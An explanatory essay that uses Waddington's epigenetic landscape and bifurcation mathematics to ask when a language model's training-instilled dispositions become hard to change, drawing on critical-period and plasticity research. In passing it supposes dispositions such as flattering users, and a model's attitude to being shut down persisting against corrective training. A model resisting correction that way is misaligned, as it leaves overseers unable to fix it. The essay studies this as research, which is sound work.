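# Waddington's epigenetic landscape as a model of how AI dispositions become hard to change in training

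## Waddington's picture of development and how a language model is trained

The epigenetic landscape is a picture of how an embryo develops. The British biologist Conrad Hal Waddington (1905–1975) drew a cell as a ball at the top of a slope with branching valleys. At each fork, the ball rolls into one valley. The valley where it stops stands for the type of cell it has become, such as a skin or nerve cell. The best-known version appeared in Waddington's 1957 book *The Strategy of the Genes*, and biologists still use it to explain why a cell that could become many types becomes one and stays that way.

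A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, also starts without any particular character and acquires one in stages. Its developers would like to know whether later training can still change a tendency it has picked up, such as flattering users. If Waddington's picture applies, the answer should depend on whether the model has already passed a fork. Few researchers have drawn this comparison explicitly. Most of the relevant evidence comes from papers that report experiments on neural networks and never mention Waddington, so interpreting their results in terms of valleys and forks is an inference.

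### The two drawings of 1957

In Waddington's drawing, a ball sits at the top of an undulating surface. Verd, Crombach and Jaeger (2014), in *Classification of transient behaviours in a time-dependent toggle switch model*, take the ball's position to be the present state of the developing system, for example the concentrations of proteins in a cell. Each valley is a route to a different kind of tissue. The ball's starting position and the shape of the ground determine which valley it follows, and if something knocks it a little way up the side, the slope brings it back. Lux (2016), in *Conrad Hal Waddingtons ‚Chreode‘*, recounts that Waddington could find no technical word for such a route, "a pathway of change which is equilibrated", meaning one to which a system tends to return after a disturbance, so he coined *chreode* from the Greek for "necessary" and "path".

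The other drawing shows the surface from underneath, where ropes run down to pegs in the ground. According to Navis's encyclopedia entry *Epigenetic Landscape*, the pegs are genes and the tension in the ropes stands for their chemical effects. A harder pull makes a deeper valley. The ropes also act on one another, so one gene rarely shapes a valley alone.

The view from below is more relevant than the view from above to whether a fate can change. Verd and colleagues stress that the surface is "not necessarily fixed". When the genes or outside signals change, the ropes pull differently and the surface changes shape. Mathematical biologists have since built on this idea, and in the models of *Dynamical landscapes of cell fate decisions*, a direction that is downhill for a cell at one time can be uphill at another. Nerlich (2019), in *From epigenetic landscapes to epigenetic pancakes*, counts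 three landscape images in Waddington's books and notes that the ball on the hill became a meme while the other two were largely forgotten.

The earliest of the three images is a river landscape by the painter John Piper, which opens Waddington's 1940 book *Organisers and Genes*. The same book has a plain diagram of branching tracks. Waddington also used a photograph of a railway sorting yard, where wagons go over a hump and run downhill through points into different sidings. Allen (2015), in *Compelled by the Diagram*, observes that these images contradict one another in various ways. For instance, the railway yard raises the question of who sets the points, which hardly comes up for a ball on a hillside.

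Waddington wrote in 1957 that the landscape gives only a "rough and ready picture" and "cannot be interpreted rigorously" (reproduced in the University of Edinburgh's *Waddington's Epigenetic Landscape*, 2012). It would therefore be unsurprising if some feature of the drawing had no match in a language model. The comparison is useful only if it gets something right about which changes are hard to make, and when.

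### Canalisation and commitment

Waddington's picture combines two ideas that are easy to confuse. Canalisation is the tendency of development to reach the same outcome despite disturbances, with disturbed paths converging again. Commitment is the point after which a cell keeps its fate even when the signal that caused it has gone, so paths that have separated at a fork do not rejoin.

Waddington's textbook chapter *The Role of Genes in the Epigenetic System* (1956) makes two claims about development. The first is that a mass of tissue in a fly develops into a leg or a wing, and it is difficult to make it develop into something in between. The second is that each of these paths is "canalised", meaning that development tends to return to its normal result after a mild disturbance. Much of the evidence came from fruit-fly wings. Waddington had described the wing abnormalities that about thirty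 genes can cause, and a fly with one mutant and one normal copy of such a gene grows a wing that looks normal. However, nearly lethal heat during a sensitive period does deform the wing, and each kind of deformity has its own sensitive period.

Canalisation in animals evolved because natural selection favours embryos that develop normally under slightly abnormal conditions. Waddington (1953), in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, tried to redirect that process in the laboratory. He heated fly pupae to 40 °C for four hours, and some of the adults had a gap in a small cross-vein of the wing or lacked the vein altogether. No fly of the original stock showed this defect without the heat. He then bred only from flies with the defect. By the fourteenth generation a few flies had it without heat shock, and further selection produced four lines in which 67 to 95 per cent had it at ordinary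 temperature. Waddington argued that selection had carved a new channel. Other geneticists have since shown that a simple threshold model can account for the result without canalisation.

A language model has no comparable ancestry. Developers keep the training recipes that work and drop the ones that fail, which is a kind of selection, but they select for good performance and not for a character that recovers from disturbance. If a model's dispositions turn out to be canalised, the explanation will have to be different from Waddington's.

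In experiments, the outer tissue of an early amphibian embryo can become skin, nerve or muscle-forming tissue, and in the great majority of cases it definitely becomes one of them. In flies, a single mutant gene can make the tip of the antenna grow into the end of a leg, with perfectly developed claws. Waddington found that genes which shorten ordinary legs also shorten this misplaced leg, while genes that normally affect the antenna tip no longer affect it. The path taken at a fork therefore also determines which later influences have any effect. The parallel prediction for language models would be that the same later training data affect two models differently if their training diverged earlier, which experimenters can test.

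Timing also matters, because a tissue can respond to a signal only for a limited period. Embryologists call this ability to respond competence, and the signal's action induction. In Navis's reading of the landscape, induction is a push on the ball. A push at a branch point can send the ball down another valley, but the same push outside the period of competence fails because the valley walls return the ball to its course. Here canalisation makes commitment last, which may be why the two are so often treated as one idea. Each can still exist without the other. A single steep valley with no forks would have canalisation but no choice between fates. Commitment without canalisation would look like a ridge with broad flat ground on either side, which would keep two groups of balls apart for good, though a small nudge would permanently shift where each ball comes to rest.

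*Tissue interactions in the developing chick diencephalon* describes two tests of how firmly a tissue is committed to its fate. A tissue is "specified" if it develops according to its fate after being moved to a neutral dish. It is "determined" if it does so even after being grafted to another part of the embryo, where it may meet contrary signals. According to *Embryonic and extraembryonic tissues during mammalian development*, specified fates can still change, while determined ones are irreversible in normal development. A study of human skin cells, *A protein phosphatase network controls the temporal and spatial dynamics of differentiation*, likewise calls commitment "typically irreversible" under physiological conditions. These qualifications matter because experimenters can do things to cells that do not happen in the body.

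The same two tests apply fairly naturally to models, though this is again an inference. The neutral dish corresponds to ending the training that instilled a tendency, or continuing with unrelated data, and checking whether the tendency survives. The graft corresponds to training directly against the tendency. Survival in the neutral case is much weaker evidence that the tendency is hard to change, because nothing has pushed the model to change it.

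### Weights, loss and the stages of training

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Training adjusts the numbers inside this calculation, which are called weights. A large model has billions of weights, and they are random before training.

The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on its training examples. In text prediction it is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A prediction made with certainty, if correct, adds nothing to the loss, while a probability of 0.01 for the right word adds about 4.6. Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. At each step the training program works out how a slight change in every weight would affect the loss, and then moves all the weights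 a little in the downhill direction:

*w*ₙₑₓₜ = *w* − η∇*L*(*w*)

*w* is the list of weights, *L* is the loss, ∇*L* is the gradient (the list of slopes, one for each weight) and η is the size of the step. Each step normally uses a small batch of examples, so its direction is only an estimate and the descent is jittery.

A random seed is the number from which a computer generates its random choices, usually including the initial weights and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seeds follow the same recipe from different starting points. Similarly, *Waddington's “Epigenetic Landscape”*, a redrawing of the landscape, uses two balls to represent two individuals with the same genes, such as identical twins, who can still develop differently. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training. Developers can return to a checkpoint and continue training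 in another direction, which can't be done with an embryo.

Training has two main parts. Pretraining is the first and longest, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Post-training covers the later stages that shape the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers combine and order these stages in different ways, but three methods recur:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on examples of the wanted answers. The loss is of the same kind as in pretraining, and the texts are different.
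- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one of them marked as better. Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, and compares the result with a frozen copy of the model from before the stage began.
- Reinforcement learning has the model write answers of its own and assigns each a score, the reward. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) the model samples several answers to one question, and training favours those with rewards above the group's average. What the model learns next therefore depends on what it already does, since an answer it never tries cannot earn a reward.

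A disposition is a model's stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. It takes flattery across many users and topics, not just one flattering reply, to establish a disposition to flatter. Path dependence is how much the final model depends on the details and order of its training. Lock-in is a disposition's resistance to later training aimed at changing it.

Path dependence and lock-in can occur separately. Training with two different seeds might produce one blunt model and one flattering model, and if a short course of fine-tuning then made them alike, this would be path dependence without lock-in. If every run ended in flattery that nobody could train away, there would be lock-in alone. Experimenters can measure the difference between Waddington's two claims. Canalisation predicts that runs with different seeds or shuffled data will arrive at the same disposition, while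 commitment predicts that runs which have separated will stay apart even after their training becomes identical.

### What would correspond to what

Waddington proposed none of the following pairings. They are inferences, and for most parts of the picture there is more than one candidate.

| Part of the picture | In an embryo | Candidates in a language model | More than one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Present state of a cell | The weights at one checkpoint; the character the model displays; the state of a conversation | Yes |
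| Surface | The courses development can take | The loss for every possible setting of the weights; a map of possible characters or conversations | Yes |
| Slope | The direction of development | The downhill direction of the loss | No, if the ball is the weights |
| Ropes | Genes and their interactions, perhaps also outside signals | Training data; the loss or reward; the design of the network | Yes |
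| Valley | A path to one kind of tissue | A course of training to which disturbed runs return; a region of low loss; a lasting disposition | Yes |
| Fork | A point where fates separate | A moment when small differences send runs towards different dispositions; a change of training stage | Yes |

The resemblance between Waddington's ball rolling downhill and a model's weights descending a "loss landscape", as machine-learning researchers put it, is partly verbal. Waddington's ball moves down the hillside as the embryo gets older, so a valley in his drawing is a path through time. Lux likewise describes the chreode as a sequence of states along a developmental course. A valley in the loss is instead a set of possible weights, and time is not one of its dimensions. A low loss also does not identify a disposition, because two models can predict their training text equally well and still behave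 differently in situations the text did not cover.

The ropes also fit language model training awkwardly. Verd and colleagues count environmental signals among the things that reshape the surface, whereas Nerlich quotes the researcher John Greally, who insists that Waddington's landscape was about genes and cell fate and "definitely not environment". Training data would resemble both environment and genes, because they come from outside the model but also mostly shape the surface.

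### Two conditions and three views

Suppose a model has passed a fork. It follows that the resulting disposition will be hard to remove only if two further conditions hold.

The landscape has to be fixed at least enough that the ridge between two valleys stays in place after the ball passes. Waddington's ropes already make this doubtful for cells, and a developer who moves from pretraining to SFT and then to reinforcement learning changes the loss each time. The condition might still hold approximately if the new loss happens to preserve the old ridges.

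Waddington's picture also requires a single developmental path. One ball rolls down once, lies in one valley at a time and reaches the later stages only through the earlier ones. Developers depart from this whenever they rewind to a checkpoint or train copies of one model in different directions. The same weights may also display quite different characters in response to different prompts, which is hard to reconcile with a ball lying in one valley.

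Research on neural networks lends some support to three views. The first is that early training commits a model to a valley, and later stages can only steer it within that valley. The second is that the route through training matters little, because runs with the same data and objective end in much the same place whatever their seeds and the order of their examples. The third is that training keeps reshaping the landscape, much as learning creates new valleys in a Hopfield network (a simple model of memory), so how long a disposition lasts depends on how later training changes the landscape around it.

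## How a cell becomes committed, and how commitment is undone

The three views disagree about what later training does to a valley. Biologists have worked out how a valley can hold a cell and how it can lose one, and the simplest case needs only one equation:

*dx*/*dt* = *x* − *x*³ + *s*

Here *x* is the state of a cell, reduced to one number, and *s* is an outside signal such as a hormone. The left-hand side is the rate at which *x* changes, so *x* rises when the right-hand side is positive, falls when it is negative, and stays the same when it is zero. This rate is also minus the slope of the curve *V*(*x*) = *x*⁴/4 − *x*²/2 − *sx*, so the cell moves downhill on that curve.

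Without a signal, the curve has two valleys, at *x* = −1 and *x* = 1, and a ridge at *x* = 0 that stands 0.25 above both. The points −1 and 1 are attractors, meaning states to which a system returns after a small push. For example, a cell nudged from −1 to −0.9 rolls back to −1. An attractor's basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. Here, the left valley's basin is all the negative numbers and the right valley's is all the positive ones. In a landscape with more dimensions, the lowest pass between two basins is a saddle.

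Now suppose that a cell sits in the left valley and the signal slowly rises. The signal tilts the whole curve to the right:

| Signal *s* | Left valley | Ridge | Right valley | Climb out of left valley | Climb out of right valley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 1.09 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| 0.385 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.15 | 0 | 0.75 |
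| 0.5 | none | none | 1.19 | – | – |

The cell hardly moves for most of the signal's rise. At *s* = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, the left valley meets the ridge and both vanish. Any stronger signal sends the cell to the right valley, the only one left. Mathematicians call this merging of valley and ridge a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. A bifurcation is a change in the number or kind of attractors, or in the routes between them, as conditions vary.

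If the signal then drops to zero, the left valley is back at −1, but the cell stays at 1. Only a signal below −0.385 will bring it back. Between the two thresholds, the cell's state depends on the signal's past values as well as its current one, which is called hysteresis. If *s* cannot go below zero, as with the concentration of a hormone, that signal cannot reverse the change.

The signal also has to last long enough. At *s* = 0.5 the cell needs about 5 units of time to travel from −1 to 0, and if the signal stops sooner, the cell slides back to where it started. At *s* = 1 the trip takes about 1.4 units. In *Dynamical landscapes of cell fate decisions*, Sáez, Briscoe and Rand use this dependence on duration to define when a cell commits. A cell has committed once it has moved far enough that it would be past the saddle if the signal returned to its old value.

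### Frog eggs, yeast and flowering

Immature frog eggs behave much like the equation. The hormone progesterone makes them mature, and *Bistability in cell signaling* (Ferrell and Xiong, 2001) reports that at an intermediate dose some eggs mature, others do not, and none stops halfway. A brief exposure has no lasting effect, but after one to two hours most eggs are committed to maturing. To illustrate the hysteresis, Ferrell and Xiong imagine an egg that never matures at 1 nanomolar of progesterone but does at 100, and that stays mature when the concentration is lowered back to 1.

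Each of the egg's parts is reversible. In a mature egg, the chemical tags that keep an enzyme called MAP kinase active are removed and replaced about once every five minutes. Ferrell and Xiong attribute the egg's memory to positive feedback, in which active MAP kinase promotes the build-up of Mos, a protein that helps to activate it. But if the feedback grows only in proportion to the amount of active enzyme, either one stray active molecule sets off the whole circuit or the feedback is too weak to keep the circuit on. One way to make both the "off" and "on" states stable is feedback that is negligible at low levels of active enzyme and then rises steeply. In later experiments on frog eggs, blocking the feedback made the response fade with the stimulus, which fits this account.

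In *Positive-feedback loops as a flexible biological module*, Ingolia and Murray (2007) added positive feedback to the system yeast cells use to respond to a mating pheromone. After a short exposure to a high dose, the response stayed on. At lower doses, it stayed on in only a fraction of the cells. So in a noisy population, a threshold can appear as a change in the fraction of cells that switch, without a sharp line between doses that work and doses that don't.

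A cell also changes slowly just after its valley disappears, because the ground where the valley used to be is still nearly flat. In the equation, the delay grows as one over the square root of *s* − 0.385, so it about doubles when the signal's excess over the threshold is cut to a quarter. Rodríguez-Maroto, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Time-dependent bistability leads to critical slowing down during floral transition in Arabidopsis*, looked for such a delay in the growing tip of a small flowering plant. The level of a protein that holds back flowering fell steeply between days 7 and 10, slowly until day 14, and then fast again, and flower buds began to appear on day 17. In their simulations, when a single valley slid gradually from one state to the other, the change could slow down but never sped up again. Only a model in which one of two valleys disappeared gave the fast, slow, fast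 pattern. This evidence is indirect, because it rests on the pace of the change and not on an attempt to reverse it, but experimenters can collect it without knowing the equation in advance.

### Valleys that split

Waddington's drawing shows something else, namely one valley dividing into two. The standard equation for that is

*dx*/*dt* = *rx* − *x*³

When *r* is negative, there is a single valley at *x* = 0. As *r* rises past zero, the valley splits into two, at √*r* and −√*r*, with a ridge of height *r*²/4 between them (a pitchfork bifurcation). At *r* = 1 the landscape is identical to the earlier one with no signal, and a cell at *x* = 1 is just as safe from small pushes. But if *r* falls back to zero, the valleys move together and merge, which returns the cell to the middle. If *r* then rises again, the cell could enter either valley by chance. You therefore can't tell from the landscape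 at one moment whether restoring the old conditions would undo the cell's fate, because that depends on which condition changed to bring the cell there.

Ferrell (2012), in *Bistability, Bifurcations, and Waddington's Epigenetic Landscape*, argues that Waddington's drawing misrepresents induction, one of the main processes in development. When an outside signal induces a cell to take on a new fate, an old valley disappears through a fold bifurcation. This makes the change irreversible, unlike the branching of valleys in Waddington's drawing. The drawing is closer to lateral inhibition, in which similar neighbouring cells compete and reshape one another's landscapes until they differ. In that process a valley does split, and the split is reversible. Ferrell's alternative landscape has many valleys and ridges from the start. Development permanently removes some of them, and competition between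 cells adds others.

The argument is right about the two types of bifurcation, but real gene circuits don't always fit just one type. *Exploring the Mechanisms of Differentiation, Dedifferentiation, Reprogramming and Transdifferentiation* describes a model of two genes that repress each other. If each gene only weakly activates itself, stronger repression splits one state smoothly into two. If self-activation is stronger, two new states appear some distance from the original while the original is still stable, and cells have to jump to reach them. The same two genes can thus produce a reversible split or an abrupt switch, depending on how strongly each activates itself.

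A clean split is also fragile, because a small constant bias in the pitchfork equation bends the original valley towards one side, while the other valley appears separately through a fold. *Dynamical landscapes of cell fate decisions* therefore treats the pitchfork as an exception that needs exact symmetry, for example between two identical cells. Nothing guarantees such symmetry between two dispositions in a language model, so folds seem more likely than pitchforks there, although this is an inference from the mathematics and not a finding about models.

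### Two ways to choose between two fates

In a landscape with one dimension and two valleys, a cell can only stay in its valley or move to the other. Real cells often leave a parent state for one of two new states, and Sáez, Briscoe and Rand describe two basic landscapes for this.

In the binary choice landscape, three valleys lie in a row with the parent state in the middle and a pass on each side. A signal makes the middle valley merge with one of the passes. All the cells then leave on that side, so the decision is all or nothing.

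In the binary flip landscape, only one pass leads out of the parent valley. The path down from the pass leads to one of the two new valleys, and a change in the signal can flip the path to the other. No valley appears or disappears when the path flips, and the flip has no visible effect until cells start to leave the parent state. When the signal is near the value at which the path flips, small random differences send some cells into one valley and some into the other, and the signal controls the proportions.

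*Statistically derived geometrical landscapes capture principles of decision-making dynamics* (Sáez, Blassberg and colleagues, 2022) reports both a binary choice and a binary flip in mouse embryonic stem cells. The researchers exposed the cells to 23 combinations and durations of the signals FGF and WNT, and measured five marker proteins at seven time points. The choice between front-end nerve tissue and a tail-end precursor fitted a binary choice. The precursor's later decision between spinal cord and mesoderm, the tissue that gives rise to muscle and bone, fitted a binary flip. Longer exposure to WNT raised the share of cells that became mesoderm.

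If the same distinction holds for training, the spread of results across random seeds is weak evidence of how firmly each run has committed. Runs that split evenly between two dispositions may have left the parent state near a flip, yet each could now be in a deep valley. Runs that all reach the same disposition may have done so because the data removed every other exit.

The flip also explains why a map of heights is not enough to predict where a cell will go. *Dynamical landscapes of cell fate decisions* writes the motion as

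*dx*/*dt* = −*G*⁻¹∇*F*

where *F* is the height and *G* is a matrix that sets how distances count in different directions. With the simplest *G*, a cell takes the steepest way down. With another, it still goes downhill but at an angle. The three researchers give an example in which *F* is exactly the same and only *G* differs. The valleys and passes stay in place, yet the path down from one pass ends in a different valley. In machine learning, *F* would correspond to the loss and *G* to part of the training method, since many common versions of gradient descent rescale the step for each weight. Two runs could then have the same loss and the same starting weights and still part ways.

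### The surface moves

Waddington's ropes could already reshape the surface, which is fixed only in the popular version of his picture. In all these models, the cell moves because the surface changes shape. On a fixed surface without noise, a cell at the bottom of a valley would never leave. Bhattacharya, Zhang and Andersen (2011), in *A deterministic map of Waddington's epigenetic landscape for cell fate specification*, warn against reading even their own computed landscape as static. According to Briscoe Lab's *The Dynamics of Cell Fate Specification In The Single Cell Era* (2024), people sometimes misread diagrams of gene networks as static too.

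Fontaine, Delás and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Landscape Analysis of cell fate decisions provides predictive models*, mapped such changes in developing nerve tissue. They measured gene activity in about 40,000 mouse cells at ten time points, then compared four doses of a drug that mimics a natural signal, Sonic Hedgehog. One cell state was stable at 10 nanomolar but not at higher doses, and a branch of other states appeared only at 100 and 500 nanomolar. They also found that some lineages separate early and later reach the same fate by different routes, which can't happen on a hillside where valleys only divide. A cell that takes one branch at a fork can therefore sometimes still reach the fate at the end of the other.

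A ridge can vanish temporarily without undoing a commitment. In the double-well equation, a cell keeps its fate through a large change in *s* if, when the change ends, the ridge is there and the cell is still on the far side of it. To undo a model's commitment, a later stage of training would have to remove the new valley or lower the ridge enough for noise to carry the model across.

### Reprogramming

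In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka showed that a mature cell's fate can be reversed. They took connective-tissue cells from mice and used viruses to add extra copies of four genes, Oct3/4, Sox2, Klf4 and c-Myc, which they had narrowed down from 24 candidates. In these first experiments, well under one per cent of the cells turned into something very like embryonic stem cells, which can form almost any tissue.

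A mature cell can also change type without returning to the stem-cell stage. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite experiments that did this by forcing the activity of one gene or a few, and note that reprogramming is often quite inefficient. They explain the conversion with a model of two genes that repress each other and activate themselves, which gives two mature states and a common parent state. When they raised the background activity of one gene, the valley for its cell type sank, and simulated cells rolled into it from the other mature state. On this account, forcing a gene tilts the landscape, as *s* does in the double-well equation, rather than pushing the cell uphill.

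In the same model, Bhattacharya and colleagues started 1,000 simulated cells in one mature state. When they made the ridges higher and steeper, far fewer cells escaped, even though the distance between the valleys stayed nearly the same. Distance between two states is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to get from one to the other. If this carries over to neural networks, a small change in the weights could be harder to bring about by training than a large one.

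They also suggest that it might be more efficient to take a cell back to the parent state and then send it down the other branch than to convert it directly. One can see why by combining the two equations:

*dx*/*dt* = *rx* − *x*³ + *s*

The signal needed to move a cell from one valley to the other is now 2(*r*/3)^(3/2). At *r* = 1 this is 0.385, as before. At *r* = 0.25 it is 0.048, an eighth as much. If *r* goes below zero, the ridge disappears and even a weak signal moves the cell smoothly across, after which *r* can rise again. A cell that resists a strong direct push may therefore need only a weak one once something has made both valleys shallower, though the total effort still depends on how hard it is to lower *r*.

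### Three tests for a trained model

These examples suggest three tests of whether training has committed a model to a disposition. None is sufficient alone, as a comparison of three simple landscapes makes clear:

| Landscape | Equation | Does the change last after the signal ends? | Is there a threshold? | What does reversal take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One valley | *dx*/*dt* = −*x* + *s* | No | No | Nothing, the state returns unaided |
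| Flat ground | *dx*/*dt* = *s* | Yes | No | An equal push the other way |
| Two valleys | *dx*/*dt* = *x* − *x*³ + *s* | Yes, if the state has crossed the ridge | Yes | A push past the opposite threshold |

Memory is the easiest to check, using an equivalent of the embryologists' neutral dish. For cells, *Dynamical landscapes of cell fate decisions* recommends removing the signal to tell a landscape with several stable states from one in which the cell depends on continued signalling. For models, the test has to continue training on unrelated data, because weights do not change once training stops and any disposition would persist. Even then, a disposition could survive because the landscape is flat there rather than because a valley holds it in place.

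A threshold distinguishes a valley from flat ground. To test for one, experimenters can train many copies of a model on different amounts of the same data, then continue training them on neutral data. If there are two valleys, the effects of small doses should fade and those of large doses should last. At doses in between, some copies should keep the disposition in full and others lose it, as with the yeast, and few should settle halfway. On flat ground, each extra dose would leave a little more of the disposition behind. The test needs a graded measure of behaviour, because a pass-or-fail score can make a steady change look like a jump.

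The third test compares the number of examples or training steps needed to reverse a change with the number needed to make it. Hysteresis alone does not make reversal harder. In the symmetrical double well, starting each time from *s* = 0, it takes a signal of 0.385 to get across and −0.385 to get back. Reversal is harder only if the new valley is the deeper one. For instance, a constant bias of 0.1 towards the right lowers the threshold for going there to 0.285 and raises the threshold for returning to 0.485, about 1.7 times as much. Needing more training for the reversal than for the original change is therefore evidence of something stronger than two stable states, but needing the same amount doesn't rule out two stable states.

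A fair comparison uses the same training method and step size in both directions, data of similar quality, and an equally demanding standard of success. The result also depends on which route the experimenters try, because under the combined equation a direct reversal can be hard even when an indirect one is easy. Restoring an old checkpoint doesn't count as a reversal, because it replaces the model's state instead of moving it.

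## The view that early training commits a model

If early training commits a model, developers have to shape its dispositions before it passes the fork in Waddington's landscape, because post-training can only make adjustments. The best argument for this view is based on how gradient descent responds to errors and doesn't depend on the landscape.

### How the first features learned could keep others out

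A feature is a pattern that a network has learned to detect and use. Suppose the right answer to a question is 1 and a model's answer is *a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are the strengths of two features. With the loss (1 − *a* − *b*)²/2, gradient descent changes each strength in proportion to the remaining error, 1 − *a* − *b*. If *a* reaches 1 while *b* is still 0, the error is zero and training does not increase *b*.

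The same could happen with dispositions. In most training examples, an honest answer also pleases the user. If a model first learned either to be honest or to please the user, it would no longer make the errors that would have taught it the other tendency. The difference would show only when an honest answer would displease the user. Later features may then build on the tendency learned first. Some complicated features are also useless until all their parts are in place, so a model may acquire them only if earlier training happened to supply the parts.

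How strongly this operates is a matter of degree, and the two extremes make opposite predictions:

| Question | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Do runs with slightly different set-ups end alike? | Often not | Yes |
| What becomes of features learned early? | They survive, and later ones build on them | Later training often replaces them |
| Does a test halfway through training predict the final model? | Yes | No, because major properties can change late |
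| Do early interventions last? | Yes | They tend to wash out |
| Can one tell which of two possible final models is likelier without following the training? | No, the order of learning matters | Yes, for example by asking which is simpler |

High path dependence would let developers examine a model while it is still simple and trust their findings later. It could also leave two companies that use nearly the same recipe with models that behave quite differently.

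A training process may fit some of the answers in a column and not others. A hundred runs with different seeds might all end alike even though a deliberate early intervention would have changed the outcome, because changing the seed never produces a change of that kind. Low path dependence can also look like high path dependence for most of a run, if a feature that forms late replaces the early ones. This can happen even when the error is already close to zero, because many training recipes penalise large weights, which can favour a replacement that needs smaller ones.

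Commitment is a stronger claim than path dependence because it also requires a threshold between distinct outcomes. Most of the evidence for commitment comes from experiments that were not designed to test for such a threshold.

### Image networks trained on blurred pictures

If one of a kitten's eyes is covered early in life, the kitten permanently loses vision in that eye, but covering it later does little harm. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for a similar early window, called a critical period, in a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They shrank each picture from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. After some number of epochs (passes through the training data), they switched to sharp pictures and trained the network for another 160 epochs, the same number that a control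 network was trained for in total.

If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its error was up to three times the control's. In another experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none when it began much later.

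Other disturbances did less lasting harm. Networks first trained on pictures that were upside down or had shuffled class labels soon caught up once the training data were normal. Replacing the pictures with random noise did lasting harm, but less than blurring them. According to Achille and colleagues, this is because noise carries no information about photographs, whereas a network trained on blurred photographs wrongly learns that photographs have no fine structure.

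To find the mechanism, the researchers measured the Fisher information of the weights, which is roughly how much the network's output changes when the weights change slightly. This information rose steeply early in training and then fell, and the network's sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it. A normally trained network relied mostly on its middle layers, whereas one trained on blurred pictures relied on the top layers. The balance shifted back towards the middle layers if the blur ended early, but if it ended late, the balance hardly moved and the first layer never learned to detect fine detail.

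This is a stricter test than survival in a neutral dish, because training on the sharp pictures worked directly against the effects of the blur. In the main experiment, later training was gentler because the step size shrank by 3 per cent per epoch, to about a sixth of its initial value after 60 epochs. But a critical period also appeared when the step size stayed constant, so the shrinking steps cannot be the only cause.

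However, the final network got gradually worse the longer the blur lasted, with no sign of a threshold. Achille and colleagues therefore doubt that blur brings the network close to a "bad attractor", because the network would then either fall in or escape completely. They suggest that a network crosses narrow bottlenecks early in training, where the loss curves steeply, and later gets trapped in a wide valley. I think the gradual decline rules out a single bad valley, but it could also come from a row of valleys, each slightly worse than the last.

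The lasting effect in these experiments was also a missing skill rather than a disposition. Post-training mostly changes how a model responds to text it can already understand, which seems closer to relabelling the pictures than to blurring them. If that comparison is fair, the experiments suggest that many dispositions should be fairly easy to change.

### Two pathways in competition

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found critical periods in networks simple enough to describe with equations. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. One version had two pathways, *a* and *b*, a bit like two eyes, and added their outputs together.

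Take a feature of strength *S*, and call the pathways' contributions to it *K*ₐ and *K*ᵦ. If the layers within each pathway start out equally strong, pathway *a* grows according to

*dK*ₐ/*dt* ∝ *K*ₐ^(2 − 2/*D*) × (*S* − *K*ₐ − *K*ᵦ)

where *D* is the number of layers, and pathway *b* follows the same rule. The bracket is the remaining error, which both pathways share, so growth stops for both when they have learned the feature between them. The power of *K* gives an advantage to whichever pathway is ahead, and the advantage increases with depth. Suppose that *S* is 10 and that the contributions start at 0.02 and 0.01. With one layer they finish almost equal. With two layers they keep their ratio and finish at 6.7 and 3.3, and with four layers they finish at about 9.9 and 0.1.

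Kleinman and colleagues then stopped pathway *b* from learning for 150 epochs in a four-layer network. When they did this at the start of training, pathway *a* learned every feature. When they started at epoch 400, pathway *a* took over only the features the network had not yet learned, and when they started at epoch 750, stopping *b* made almost no difference. They also blocked *b* for the first 200 epochs while permanently preventing *a* from learning one feature. Pathway *b* later learned only that feature. This matches an older experiment on animals that had one eye covered and part of the other eye's retina damaged.

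This is the simplest case of the argument about early features, and it shows that the argument can hold even when the network is barely committed. The early interruption had a lasting effect on how the pathways divided the work, but the complete network computed the same function however they divided it. The loss depends only on the sum of the contributions, so every division that adds up to *S* is equally good and no ridge separates one from another. In terms of the earlier tests, the network has memory even though the landscape is flat. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) adds that the effect depends on a manufactured defect in one half of the network, for which the other half compensates.

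In another experiment, early training did change what the network could do. The network had to fill in a 100 × 100 table from 2,000 known entries, much as a film service might predict customers' missing ratings. Kleinman and colleagues first trained a three-layer network on a table built from ten underlying patterns, and then on one built from five. If the first stage was long, the network kept surplus patterns and predicted the missing entries less accurately, even after 30,000 more epochs. Starting with a table built from only two patterns did no harm.

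When the network had 4,000 known entries to learn from, the damage disappeared. It ended with exactly five patterns no matter how long it had trained on the other table, so the early training had affected only what the later data left undetermined.

For language models, this suggests that the total amount of later training matters less than how much of it bears on a given disposition. Training on billions of words about cooking and programming may leave a model's attitude to being shut down as easy to change as it was before. An early influence on that attitude could then last because later training didn't affect it, without a valley holding it in place.

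### Networks that stop learning

A network can also become less able to learn new things. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on changing tasks, using reinforcement-learning problems and photographs from ImageNet. With standard training methods, the deep networks gradually became worse at learning, until they learned no better than a shallow network.

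*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) lists several mechanisms that researchers have proposed: the curvature of the loss, growing weights, a shrinking variety of features and inactive features. Features can become inactive because, in many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If its input becomes negative for every training example, small changes to the unit's weights no longer affect the loss, so its gradient is zero and it stays inactive.

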